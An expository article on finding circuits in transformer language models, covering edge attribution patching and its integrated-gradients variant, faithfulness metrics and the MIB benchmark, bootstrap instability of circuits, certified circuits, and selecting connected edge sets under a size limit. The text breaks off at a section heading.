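# Selecting connected circuits from noisy attribution scores: thresholding, submodular approximation and integer programming

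## Circuits, attribution scores and the two-step search for a subgraph

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained model by working out what its internal parts do. Even a language model that is tiny by current standards has tens of thousands of connections between its parts, and a circuit for a narrow task may keep a few dozen or a few hundred of them. To find a circuit, researchers usually first give every connection a score that estimates how much the behaviour depends on it, then use the scores to choose which connections to keep.

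Choosing connections by their attribution scores is harder than it looks, because the scores are noisy estimates and the high-scoring connections may not join up into anything that could carry information from the model's input to its output. Researchers must decide whether to require the chosen connections to join up, how few to keep, and whether it is worth the computing time to prove that no better set exists. Systems biologists have faced much the same questions about networks of genes and proteins since 2002.

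### The computation graph

Most circuit research on language models concerns transformers, the architecture that nearly all such models use. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Finally, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a number that is higher for tokens more likely to come next.

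Each component adds its output to the residual stream, which is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Every component can therefore read from every component before it, however many layers lie between them. The model's computation graph has a node for each component and an arrow from each node to all later ones, so it is a directed graph without cycles.

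*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. Each head takes three separate inputs: the query and key, which determine where it attends, and the value, which determines what it copies. Each connection into a head therefore counts as three edges. Heads in the first layer can read only the embedding, heads in the second can read 14 sources (the embedding and the first layer's 12 heads and MLP), and heads in the twelfth can read 144. Over all layers that makes 870 sources, and 870 × 12 heads × 3 inputs gives 31,320 edges. The MLPs, which also read the heads of their own layer, add 1,014 edges, and the output adds 157, one for each node upstream of it. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so nobody picks edges by eye in larger models.

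A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can choose how fine-grained the nodes are, and that a node can also be a single neuron or a head at one token position. Heads and MLPs are the usual compromise.

### Patching one edge

Finding which edges matter requires a behaviour narrow enough to measure. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", measures how well it does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the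 right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Each sentence gets a corrupted partner with the same structure but without the information that settles the answer. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", after which "Mary" and "John" are about equally likely. Activation patching first runs the model on the corrupted sentence and stores every component's output. It then runs the model on the clean sentence, but at one edge, from component u to component v, it gives v the stored corrupted output of u in place of the clean one. Everything downstream recomputes, and the change in the logit difference is measured. A large fall means the behaviour depended on that edge.

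The experiment intervenes on the model, so its evidence is causal, but it mainly detects the parts of the model that respond differently to the two sentences. Both sentences should continue with a name, so the parts that determine that the next word should be a name behave alike in both runs, and patching them changes little.

Some edges work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues, searching largely by hand, found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Its "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, while its "negative name mover" heads make that name less likely. They speculate that the negative heads help the model hedge and so avoid large penalties when it is wrong. Whether a circuit should include such heads is an issue for every measure of circuit quality.

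Patching takes a lot of compute because each edge needs its own run of the model. Patching every edge in GPT-2 small for a thousand sentence pairs would take over 32 million runs.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Attribution patching is a fast approximation that uses gradients in place of all those runs. Nanda proposed it in *Attribution Patching*, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied it to every edge of the graph in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, calling the method edge attribution patching (EAP).

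Write L for a loss that rises as the model gets worse at the task. Hanna and colleagues simply take minus the logit difference. Let zᵤ be the output of component u on the clean run and z′ᵤ its output on the corrupted run. The input of v is a sum in which zᵤ is one term, so patching the edge from u to v shifts that input by exactly z′ᵤ − zᵤ. For a small shift, the loss changes by about the shift times the slope:

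L(patched) − L(clean) ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here ∇ᵥL is the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each number in v's input on the clean run. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The right-hand side is the EAP score. A positive score means that corrupting the edge would raise the loss, so the edge helps with the task. A negative score means the edge works against the task.

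This saves computation because v's input is a sum. Changing one term by a given amount changes the whole sum by the same amount, so one gradient at v can be used to score every edge into v, as Syed and colleagues show. A single backward pass, as used in training, computes the gradients at all components. Scoring all 32,491 edges therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass per sentence pair.

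A first-order estimate is good only while the gradient between the clean and corrupted activations stays close to its value at the starting point. Nanda found the approximation decent for small components, such as the output of one head, but bad for the whole residual stream, and recommended it for generating hypotheses to check with slower methods. The worst case is a zero gradient. Suppose the logit difference depends on a single activation a, rising one for one with a until a reaches 1 and then staying level. If a is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input, patching has a large effect, lowering the logit difference from 1 to 0. But the gradient at a = 3 is zero, so the EAP score is also zero.

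With some losses, EAP scores every edge at zero. One example is KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL divergence between the unpatched model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, and the gradient at a minimum is zero.

Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP-IG, borrows from integrated gradients, a 2017 method for crediting a model's output to parts of its input. It collects the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean input and averages. With x for the clean token embeddings, x′ for the corrupted ones and m for the number of steps, the score is

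(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), with k running from 1 to m.

In the toy case, if a changes linearly with the blended input, five steps put it at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The loss has gradient −1 at the first point and 0 at the other four, so the average is −0.2 and the score is (0 − 3) × (−0.2) = 0.6. This underestimates the true effect of 1, but the edge no longer scores zero. With m = 1 the formula reduces to plain EAP. Hanna and colleagues found that results barely changed beyond three steps and chose five to be safe, which makes the method about five times slower than EAP, though it still takes very little compute.

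The difference between EAP and EAP-IG shows on a subject–verb agreement task, where the model must follow "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP's circuits reproduced none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 edges, partly because many of their heads had no selected edge leading into them. Such a head receives only corrupted input, so it might as well be outside the circuit. When Hanna and colleagues pruned these heads, nothing remained of the circuits of 100 and 200 edges. EAP-IG avoided this problem by giving a high score to the edge from the embedding to the first MLP, which is essential to the task. It was better than EAP at picking out the top few dozen edges, but across all edges its errors against true patching were hardly smaller.

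### Faithfulness, CPR and CMD

Scores are a means to an end, and the usual test of the end is faithfulness. Keep the circuit's edges clean, give every other edge its corrupted value, all at the same time, and measure the task again. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is now the logit difference, C the circuit, N the whole network and ∅ the empty circuit, with every edge corrupted. On Hanna and colleagues' IOI sentences GPT-2 small has a logit difference of 3.80 when clean and 0.03 when corrupted. A circuit that reaches 3.05 has a faithfulness of (3.05 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03), or 0.80. Nothing stops the ratio from passing 1. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers might reach a logit difference of 5, and its faithfulness would then be 1.32: it does the task "better" than the model that it is supposed to explain.

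Faithfulness also depends on what replaces the missing edges. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, and other researchers have used zeros. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, comes with a warning that changing this choice can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Larger circuits are also not always more faithful. In one example from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a measure of unfaithfulness rose from 0.267 with 31 edges to around 80 in a larger circuit.

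A verdict on a single circuit at a single size is therefore fragile, and Mueller and colleagues judge a method by its whole curve of faithfulness against size. Let Cₖ be the circuit that the method picks when it may keep a proportion k of the edges. Then

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and it is higher for circuits that include the parts that help performance. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, and a circuit does well by behaving like the model, including its faults. The same attribution scores can be used for both metrics if the edges are ranked differently. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) note in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that the benchmark's code ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

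Suppose a useless method recovers nothing with half the edges, while the whole model recovers everything. If a straight line joins those points, CPR is 0.25 and CMD is 0.75. Mueller and colleagues report the same CMD for randomly scored edges in GPT-2 small on IOI, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG. Good methods often have a CPR well above 1. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that EAP-IG reached 3.20 for Gemma-2 on IOI, because ranking by signed score leaves the harmful edges until last.

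*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalizes methods that correctly find strong negative components, because including those components in a circuit lowers its faithfulness. Both measures also mostly evaluate circuits too large for anyone to read, since circuits with 2% of the edges or fewer take up only one fiftieth of the horizontal axis. Hanna and colleagues were aiming for circuits of 1–2%.

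### The benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests all methods on the same tasks, with the same corrupted version of each input, and uses a private test set for its public leaderboard. One of its two tracks covers circuits. The other covers finding single variables in a model's activations and is not relevant to edge selection. The circuit track uses four small language models and leaves out some model-task pairs, mainly those where the model does the task badly.

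| Task | What the model must do | Training examples | Models with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the recipient | 10,000 | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | 34,400 additions, 17,400 subtractions | Llama-3.1 8B |
| Multiple choice (MCQA) | Give the letter of a colour stated in the prompt | 110 | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
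| ARC Easy | Answer school science questions | 2,251 | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| ARC Challenge | Answer harder ones | 1,119 | Llama-3.1 8B |

Mueller and colleagues trained a fifth model to perform IOI using a known circuit, which makes it possible to check directly whether a method finds the right edges. The correct circuits in the language models are unknown. For those models, entrants submit circuits at nine sizes: 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the edges, or from 32 to about 16,000 edges in GPT-2 small. The whole model is a tenth point on the curve.

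Actually patching every edge, rather than approximating the effect as EAP does, did not always give the best circuits. On IOI, its CMD was an excellent 0.02 for GPT-2 small but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG had 0.02. Patching took so long that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples, which may explain some of this. They also note that patching tests each edge alone, with the rest of the model intact, whereas thousands of edges are corrupted together when a circuit is evaluated. Even a perfect score for each edge would therefore not determine which set of edges is best.

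### Scoring, then selecting

Arad and colleagues describe the usual pipeline as two stages, scoring the components of the graph and selecting a subset of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) formalizes this by treating the scores as averages over a sample of inputs and the circuit as the output of a selection procedure, given those averages and settings such as a size limit or a connectivity requirement. The scores therefore vary with the sample, and changing the procedure or its settings can produce a different circuit for the same model.

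Nikankin and colleagues remark that the second stage had received limited attention, and the earlier papers suggest why. When patching was the only way to get scores, scoring took most of the computation, so researchers concentrated on it. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, had no separate selection stage. It tested edges one after another and dropped each one whose removal did less damage than a set threshold. Syed and colleagues sorted the edges and kept the top k. They also reported results for all values of k, as a curve showing how well the ranking recovered circuits that people had found by hand. That test evaluates the ranking and barely depends on the selection rule. Hanna and colleagues noticed that the top-k rule left dead ends and replaced it with a greedy search that grows the circuit backwards from the output, but they described the algorithm in an appendix to a paper about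 scores.

MIB made it practical to hold the scores fixed, vary the selection and measure the effect on faithfulness. But of the three teams that entered the circuit track of the 2025 shared task, a competition built on the benchmark, only Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly on selection. Scoring methods are also still improving. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that a newer method, RelP, has the best CMD on three of the benchmark's five tasks for Llama-3.1 and the second best on the other two.

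Biologists faced the selection problem with poor scores that they could not easily improve. Their graph is an interaction network, whose nodes are genes or proteins and whose edges record which of them are known to act on or bind to one another. An experiment, such as a comparison of diseased and healthy tissue, gives each gene a noisy score for how strongly it responded. Among thousands of genes, some will look responsive by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for a group of responsive genes that are also neighbours in the network, so biologists search for an active module, which is a connected part of the network with a high total score. Unlike the scores used to find circuits, the biological scores are usually on nodes instead of edges, and many of the interactions have no direction. Biologists also have no easy counterpart to faithfulness, because they cannot rerun the tissue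 with every gene outside the module set to its healthy value.

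## How noisy attribution scores are and how resampling exposes it

Attribution scores have three kinds of error, and using more prompts reduces only the first. Sampling error arises because a score is an average over a limited number of prompts, and different prompts would give a different average. Approximation error comes from using gradients instead of patching. Additivity error arises because the effects of patching edges one at a time may not add up to the effect of corrupting them all together, for example when either of two edges can compensate for the loss of the other.

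Let S be the set of edges left out of a circuit, and Δ(S) the average rise in the loss when all of them are corrupted together. For each edge e in S, let μₑ be the average effect of patching e alone, mₑ its average EAP score over every prompt that could belong to the task, and m̂ₑ its average score over the prompts in the sample. The summed scores misjudge the damage by

Σ m̂ₑ − Δ(S) = Σ (m̂ₑ − mₑ) + Σ (mₑ − μₑ) + [Σ μₑ − Δ(S)].

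The terms on the right are the sampling, approximation and additivity errors, in that order. If an edge's score has standard deviation σ across prompts, its average over n independent prompts has a standard error of σ/√n, so quadrupling the number of prompts halves the sampling error. But more prompts do not bring mₑ closer to μₑ. An edge whose gradient is zero on every clean input gets an EAP score of zero however many prompts are used. Patching every edge on every possible prompt would still leave the additivity error.

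The effect of sampling error on the selection depends on the gaps between scores. Take two edges with true average effects of 0.102 and 0.100, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. With 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of 0.01, which is five times the gap. If the errors are independent, the edge with the larger true effect scores higher only about 56% of the time. Making the gap twice its own standard error would take 20,000 prompts. Among 32,491 edges, many near the cut-off may be this close together. Swapping two of them hardly changes the circuit's total score, but it changes which edges the researcher interprets.

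### Agreement with activation patching

Hanna and colleagues measured the approximation error by patching every edge of GPT-2 small on six tasks and comparing the results with the gradient scores. Pearson correlation is 1 when two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line. It was above 0.8 between EAP-IG and patching on every task, and always lower for EAP. Under Kendall correlation, which compares only the order of the edges, EAP was closer to patching than EAP-IG was.

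The two results are compatible. A few edges with very large effects dominate a Pearson correlation, whereas Kendall correlation gives every pair of edges the same weight. Most edges have almost no effect on the task, so the order within most pairs is irrelevant. Hanna and colleagues therefore also computed what share of the top n edges by patching are in the top n by gradient score. EAP-IG generally did better only up to an n of about 50, but the circuits they were looking for have 325 to 650 edges.

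Accuracy only partly explains why EAP-IG finds more faithful circuits. The usual advice for integrated gradients is to take 20 to 300 steps, which brings the result within 5% of the exact integral, but three are enough for EAP-IG. A simpler method, which averages only the gradients at the clean and corrupted inputs, did about as well on five of the six tasks. A rough score seems good enough as long as it does not miss an essential edge.

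Exact patching scores have no approximation error. On IOI, circuits built from them quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG with logit difference levelled off around 0.6. On two other tasks, exact scores had no clear advantage. On a sixth task, where the model must continue "diamonds, and other" with a word such as "gems", EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness with 2,000 edges, and the circuits from exact scores did not.

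So better scores for single edges do not guarantee a better circuit. This is what one would expect if additivity error matters, but the evidence is indirect. Hanna and colleagues selected edges by absolute score to include those that work against the task, and they suspect that the KL version may have done well by missing some of them.

### Variation between prompts and between samples

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* has the most thorough measurements of sampling error. The researchers first computed exact patching effects in GPT-2 small for IOI and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model must continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean, and for EAP scores it was often larger than the mean.

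With 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, which sounds tolerable. With EAP it would be 10% or more. The researchers describe the difference as noise that the gradient estimate adds, but that doesn't fully explain it. EAP's scores generally had a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects, and the ratio of standard deviation to mean rose because the mean shrank proportionally more. Either way, this ratio is what matters for telling edges apart.

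Some of the spread in scores reflects real differences between prompts. A model may rely on an edge for some sentences and hardly use it for others. Adding prompts then improves the estimate of the average score, but it doesn't make that average describe any single prompt more accurately.

To see what this does to circuits, the researchers used the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result would change with new data. Each bootstrap resample draws as many prompts as the original dataset contains, with replacement, so some prompts repeat and about 37% are left out. The researchers made 100 resamples for each combination of task and model, ran EAP-IG on each, and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a newer model with about a billion parameters) and a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions.

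They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edge in common. Two random circuits, each with 1% of GPT-2 small's edges, would score about 0.005. The researchers also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

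| Task | Model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Overlap, paraphrases | Circuit error, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
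| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 |

The mean overlap was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 between circuits from newly generated datasets and 0.799 between circuits from paraphrased prompts. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The paraphrase average excludes subject–verb agreement, because the researchers thought its prompts were too simple to paraphrase. On the other five combinations, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

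Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than generating new ones did, which is odd because averages over bootstrap resamples should, in theory, vary about as much as averages over new samples of the same size. The researchers suggest that individual edges fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism survives a change of wording or content. But for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, circuit error was 0.66 under the bootstrap and only 0.15 with new datasets. A difference that large suggests that something else also changed between the experiments, perhaps the number of prompts. The bootstrap results are good evidence of instability, but the comparison with new datasets is hard to interpret.

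The table also shows that a stable circuit can be a bad one. On subject–verb agreement, the Llama circuits overlapped more than on the other tasks, yet they disagreed with the full model on at least three quarters of the prompts.

Changing the method's settings had larger effects than changing the data. The researchers ran seven configurations on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with the median of the seven. On Greater-Than, one configuration took the median score over prompts instead of the sum, and replaced missing edges with corrupted values instead of averages. Its circuit had 10 edges and shared 3 of them with the 28-edge median circuit, a Jaccard index of 0.086. Both circuits disagreed with the model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither was clearly the better explanation, and several different circuits may pass the same test.

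The lowest overlap on IOI, 0.071, is less informative. It came from two circuits, one with 9 edges and one with 6, that shared one edge. Both disagreed with the model on 69% of the prompts, so there is little reason to expect either to contain the mechanism.

A larger sweep over settings, for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than, gave more encouraging results. Its 330 circuits used only 464 of the 32,491 edges. Ninety-four edges appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and the edge from the eleventh layer's MLP to the output appeared in 91.5%. The circuits all fell within the same small part of the graph and often shared a few edges there, but they differed in the rest. The researchers acknowledge that the Jaccard index counts all edges equally, so it can be low even when circuits share their most important edges.

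They propose counting a circuit as stable only if its mean Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap resamples is above 0.8. Two circuits of equal size have an index of 0.8 when they share 89% of their edges. Of the eight combinations in the table, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement passes. The researchers call the threshold tentative, and it is hard to apply to very small circuits because two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an index of only 0.71.

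They also acknowledge that they studied only EAP and its variants, on three simple tasks, and measured exact effects in just one model. They add that instability does not prove the data are compatible with many circuits, because some of it may come from small samples or poor approximations, which better methods could fix.

### Certifying edges by a vote

If circuits change from one sample to the next, we can keep only the edges selected in almost every sample. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) adds a guarantee to this approach. Its procedure works with any method that takes a dataset and returns a circuit. On GPT-2 small, that method is EAP-IG, with a fixed share of top-scoring edges kept. Nikankin and colleagues also use a bootstrap filter before their integer program, but without a guarantee.

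The procedure deletes each prompt from the dataset independently with a fixed probability q, then finds a circuit using the remaining prompts. It repeats this 1,000 times with new random deletions. The procedure includes an edge if it belongs to the circuit in more than a fraction τ of runs, say 90%, and excludes an edge if it is absent in more than a fraction τ of runs. It abstains on all other edges, which also stay out of the final circuit.

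A statistical test accounts for the number of edges tested and for sampling error, since 1,000 runs only estimate how often each edge would be selected. When the threshold is 90% and all of GPT-2 small's edges are tested, an edge must be selected in about 95% of the runs to pass. The software can score each prompt once and reuse the scores, so the runs need not be slow. In a test on an image model, 1,000 runs took only 2.4 times as long as one.

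The guarantee concerns edits to the dataset, where one edit means adding, removing or replacing one prompt. It holds for up to r edits, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log q⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. The reasoning behind the formula is short. Suppose someone edits r prompts. A run that happens to delete all of them is unaffected, and this happens with probability qʳ. The edits can therefore shift an edge's share of the votes by at most 1 − qʳ. An edge that starts above τ keeps its majority if τ − (1 − qʳ) is at least one half, and solving for r gives the formula.

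For IOI, Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.90 and q = 0.95. Then log 0.6 / log 0.95 is 9.96, so r is 9. Nine edits can lower an edge's share by at most 1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37, from 0.90 to 0.53.

Anani and colleagues state their theorem more strongly than this argument supports. They claim that the certified decisions themselves do not change within r edits. The proof establishes only that most runs would still select an edge whose share fell to 0.53. That edge would no longer clear the threshold of 0.90, so the procedure would abstain and the edge would leave the circuit.

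For each task, they used 100 prompts to find circuits, then tested the circuits on 100 new prompts of the same kind and on 100 with added distractions. Accuracy is the share of prompts for which the circuit's most likely next token is correct. The table gives each method's best accuracy and the share of edges it needed.

| Task | Test prompts | EAP-IG: accuracy, edges | Certified: accuracy, edges | Edits covered (r) |
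|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Same kind | 100%, 30.0% | 100%, 12.9% | 9 |
| IOI, harder version | Same kind | 100%, 20.0% | 100%, 12.5% | 42 |
| Greater-Than | Same kind | 100%, 4.0% | 100%, 1.0% | 50 |
| IOI | With distractions | 99%, 80.0% | 100%, 48.7% | 8 |
| IOI, harder version | With distractions | 85%, 30.0% | 91%, 29.7% | 42 |
| Greater-Than | With distractions | 100%, 4.0% | 100%, 0.8% | 59 |

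The certified circuits are smaller with no loss of accuracy, so many of the edges selected in only some samples are not needed for the right answer. Some certified circuits are still too large to read, since 12.9% of GPT-2 small's edges is about 4,200. The comparison somewhat favours certification, because Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of τ and q for each row and report the one with the highest accuracy on the test prompts, while plain EAP-IG had only circuit size to tune.

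The largest values of r call for caution because they come from q = 0.99, at which a run keeps on average one prompt out of 100 and 37% of runs keep none. An edge therefore cannot get 85% or more of the votes unless the software counts the empty runs in its favour or redraws them, and redrawing them would violate the assumption behind the formula. The values of 8 and 9 for IOI do not have this problem, because those runs keep about five prompts each and are almost never empty.

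The certificate covers only sampling error, whatever the value of r. All 1,000 runs use the same scoring method, the same kind of corrupted prompt and the same measure of success, so they share any bias these introduce. If EAP-IG gives an important edge a score near zero on every prompt, every run leaves the edge out, and the procedure certifies its exclusion. Resampling also doesn't remove additivity error, because each run still scores edges one at a time.

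The vote also doesn't guarantee a connected circuit. The certified circuit consists of the included edges and the components at their ends, and nothing in the procedure checks that they form paths from input to output. Even if every run returned a connected circuit, the vote could disconnect it. Suppose every run selects the edge from the input to head A. Half the runs continue from A to the output through head B, and the other half through head C. The first edge gets all the votes and the other four get half each. With a threshold of 90%, only the edge into A survives, so nothing connects A to the output. The accuracy figures show that enough paths survived in GPT-2 small for the circuits to work, but some certified edges may still not lead to the output.

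### Gradients across paraphrases

Another method aims for consistency at the scoring stage. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits depend too much on how researchers design corrupted prompts, so their method scores components without them. It uses 100 examples of a task, each in five paraphrases. For each example, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights on every paraphrase, then averages the five gradients in the hope that the effects of wording will cancel out.

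The method next looks for directions that the 100 averaged gradients share. It treats each layer's attention heads and MLP as separate blocks and applies a singular value decomposition to each block's gradients. This finds a small set of directions that together account for 95% of the gradients' squared length. A component's score is the product of two numbers. The first measures how consistently its block's gradients point the same way across examples. The second is the component's share of the common directions, adjusted for its number of weights.

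On IOI in GPT-2 small, the new method's ten highest-scoring heads all belonged to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, and EAP-IG did equally well. The new method did worse further down the ranking. Its average precision, which is higher when the 26 heads are nearer the top, was 0.694, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for EAP and its variants and about 0.18 for a random order. It tended to miss heads that detect the repeated name. In patching tests on twelve tasks, it did about as well as the EAP methods on most and somewhat worse on three.

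The evidence for greater consistency is thinner. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of paraphrases from 2 to 15, and average precision on IOI stayed between 0.65 and 0.68. The method is therefore not sensitive to that setting, but the lack of improvement is surprising if wording is an important source of noise. The experiment also measures agreement with a known circuit, not overlap between circuits found with different sets of prompts. The paraphrases also depend on the researchers' choices, because a language model drafted the templates and the researchers edited or rejected those that failed their checks. The method scores 144 heads and 24 MLP weight matrices but none of the edges between them, so a researcher who trusts the ranking still has to work out how the chosen components connect.

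## The objective, the size limit and the connectivity constraint

Once every edge has a score, finding a circuit becomes an optimization problem: choose the edges with the highest total score, subject to a limit on their number and a requirement that they join up. Nikankin and colleagues state it for a graph with a source s, the model's input, and a target t, its output. Let a(e) be the score of edge e and k the size limit. The task is to find the set of edges C that

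maximizes Σ a(e) over the edges e in C, subject to |C| ≤ k and C being a valid circuit.

C uses a component if C contains an edge into or out of it. A circuit is valid if every component it uses lies on a path of selected edges from s to t. Without this requirement, part of the size limit could go to components that receive only corrupted input or have no selected edge leading out and so can't affect the answer.

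The total, or score objective, is a proxy for faithfulness that is much faster to compute. Adding up a few hundred scores is almost instant, whereas measuring faithfulness requires running the model again for every candidate circuit.

A graph with two components, A and B, is enough to show most of the difficulty. Its edge scores are 0.05 for s→A, 0.50 for A→t, 0.90 for s→B and 0.40 for B→t.

| Selected edges | Number | Total score | Valid? |
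|---|---|---|---|
| s→A, A→t | 2 | 0.55 | Yes |
| s→B, B→t | 2 | 1.30 | Yes |
| s→B, A→t | 2 | 1.40 | No |
| s→B, A→t, B→t | 3 | 1.80 | No |
| All four | 4 | 1.85 | Yes |

If validity didn't matter, we could solve the problem by sorting the edges by score and taking the top k, leaving out any with negative scores because they lower the total. A set of k edges that omits one of the top k must contain a lower-ranked edge, and swapping the two cannot lower the total.

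With a limit of two edges, sorting by score selects s→B and A→t, which total 1.40 but don't form a valid circuit, because no selected edge leads out of B or into A. The best valid circuit with two edges scores 1.30. Raising the limit to three doesn't improve this score, because no valid circuit has exactly three edges, but raising it to four increases the best score to 1.85. The four-edge circuit includes s→A, the lowest-scoring edge in the graph, only because A→t would not be connected to s without it.

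### Signed and absolute scores

The objective leaves open whether a(e) keeps its sign. Suppose that the effects of corrupting edges simply added up. Corrupting everything outside C would then lower the logit difference by the sum of the omitted scores, and the circuit's faithfulness would be

f(C) ≈ 1 − Σ a(e) / (m(N) − m(∅)), with the sum over the edges outside C.

The scores of all edges have a fixed sum, so maximizing the signed total inside the circuit minimizes the total outside it and makes f as large as possible, which suits CPR. For a good CMD, the omitted scores should instead sum to about zero. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so selecting edges by |a(e)| minimizes an upper bound on the distance between f and 1.

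That bound can be loose. On the IOI sentences that Hanna and colleagues used, the denominator is 3.77. Omitting one edge with a score of −0.40 would raise f from 1 to about 1.11. Omitting a second edge, with a score of +0.40, would bring f back to 1, so the circuit would look perfectly faithful despite lacking two strong parts of the mechanism. Ranking edges by absolute score places both high and so tends to keep both. Hanna and colleagues prefer absolute scores for this reason, because they want circuits to be complete as well as faithful. They expect that many different circuits can reach a given faithfulness but that few of them are complete.

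The choice depends on whether the researcher wants the components that promote a behaviour or the whole mechanism. Mueller and colleagues note that many researchers mix the two aims, for example by selecting components with any strong effect and then judging the circuit by its performance.

Nikankin and colleagues found that selecting edges by absolute score can fill a circuit with too many negative edges, which lowers its faithfulness. They therefore reserved a fixed share of the k places for edges with positive scores and filled the rest by absolute score. Although they chose the share separately for each model and task, this change alone improved CMD on only three of the six combinations they tested. It lowered CMD from 0.041 to 0.022 for GPT-2 small on IOI but raised it from 0.042 to 0.055 for Gemma-2 on ARC Easy.

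The sign also affects how much of the limit a solution uses. Absolute scores are never negative, so adding a path never lowers the total, and the best circuit can grow until nothing more fits. With signed scores, the best circuit may stop growing earlier, though it may still include a negative edge as a connector. For example, if s→A scored −0.05 instead of 0.05, all four edges would total 1.75, still more than 1.30.

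### What counts towards the limit

Some methods select whole components or single neurons instead of edges, so a fair size limit needs a common unit. Mueller and colleagues count a component as all of its outgoing edges, and a neuron (one of the numbers in the component's output) as the corresponding fraction of those edges.

Whole components therefore use up much of the size limit. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges: 37 into each of the eleven later layers, one to the MLP in its own layer and one to the output. A circuit limited to 1% of the edges can have only 324, so it can't include even one such head with all its edges. Mueller and colleagues think this is probably why circuits built from whole components do badly on their benchmark. For GPT-2 small on IOI, attribution patching with integrated gradients has a CMD of 0.27 when it scores components and 0.03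 when it scores edges (EAP-IG).

### Why local rules are enough

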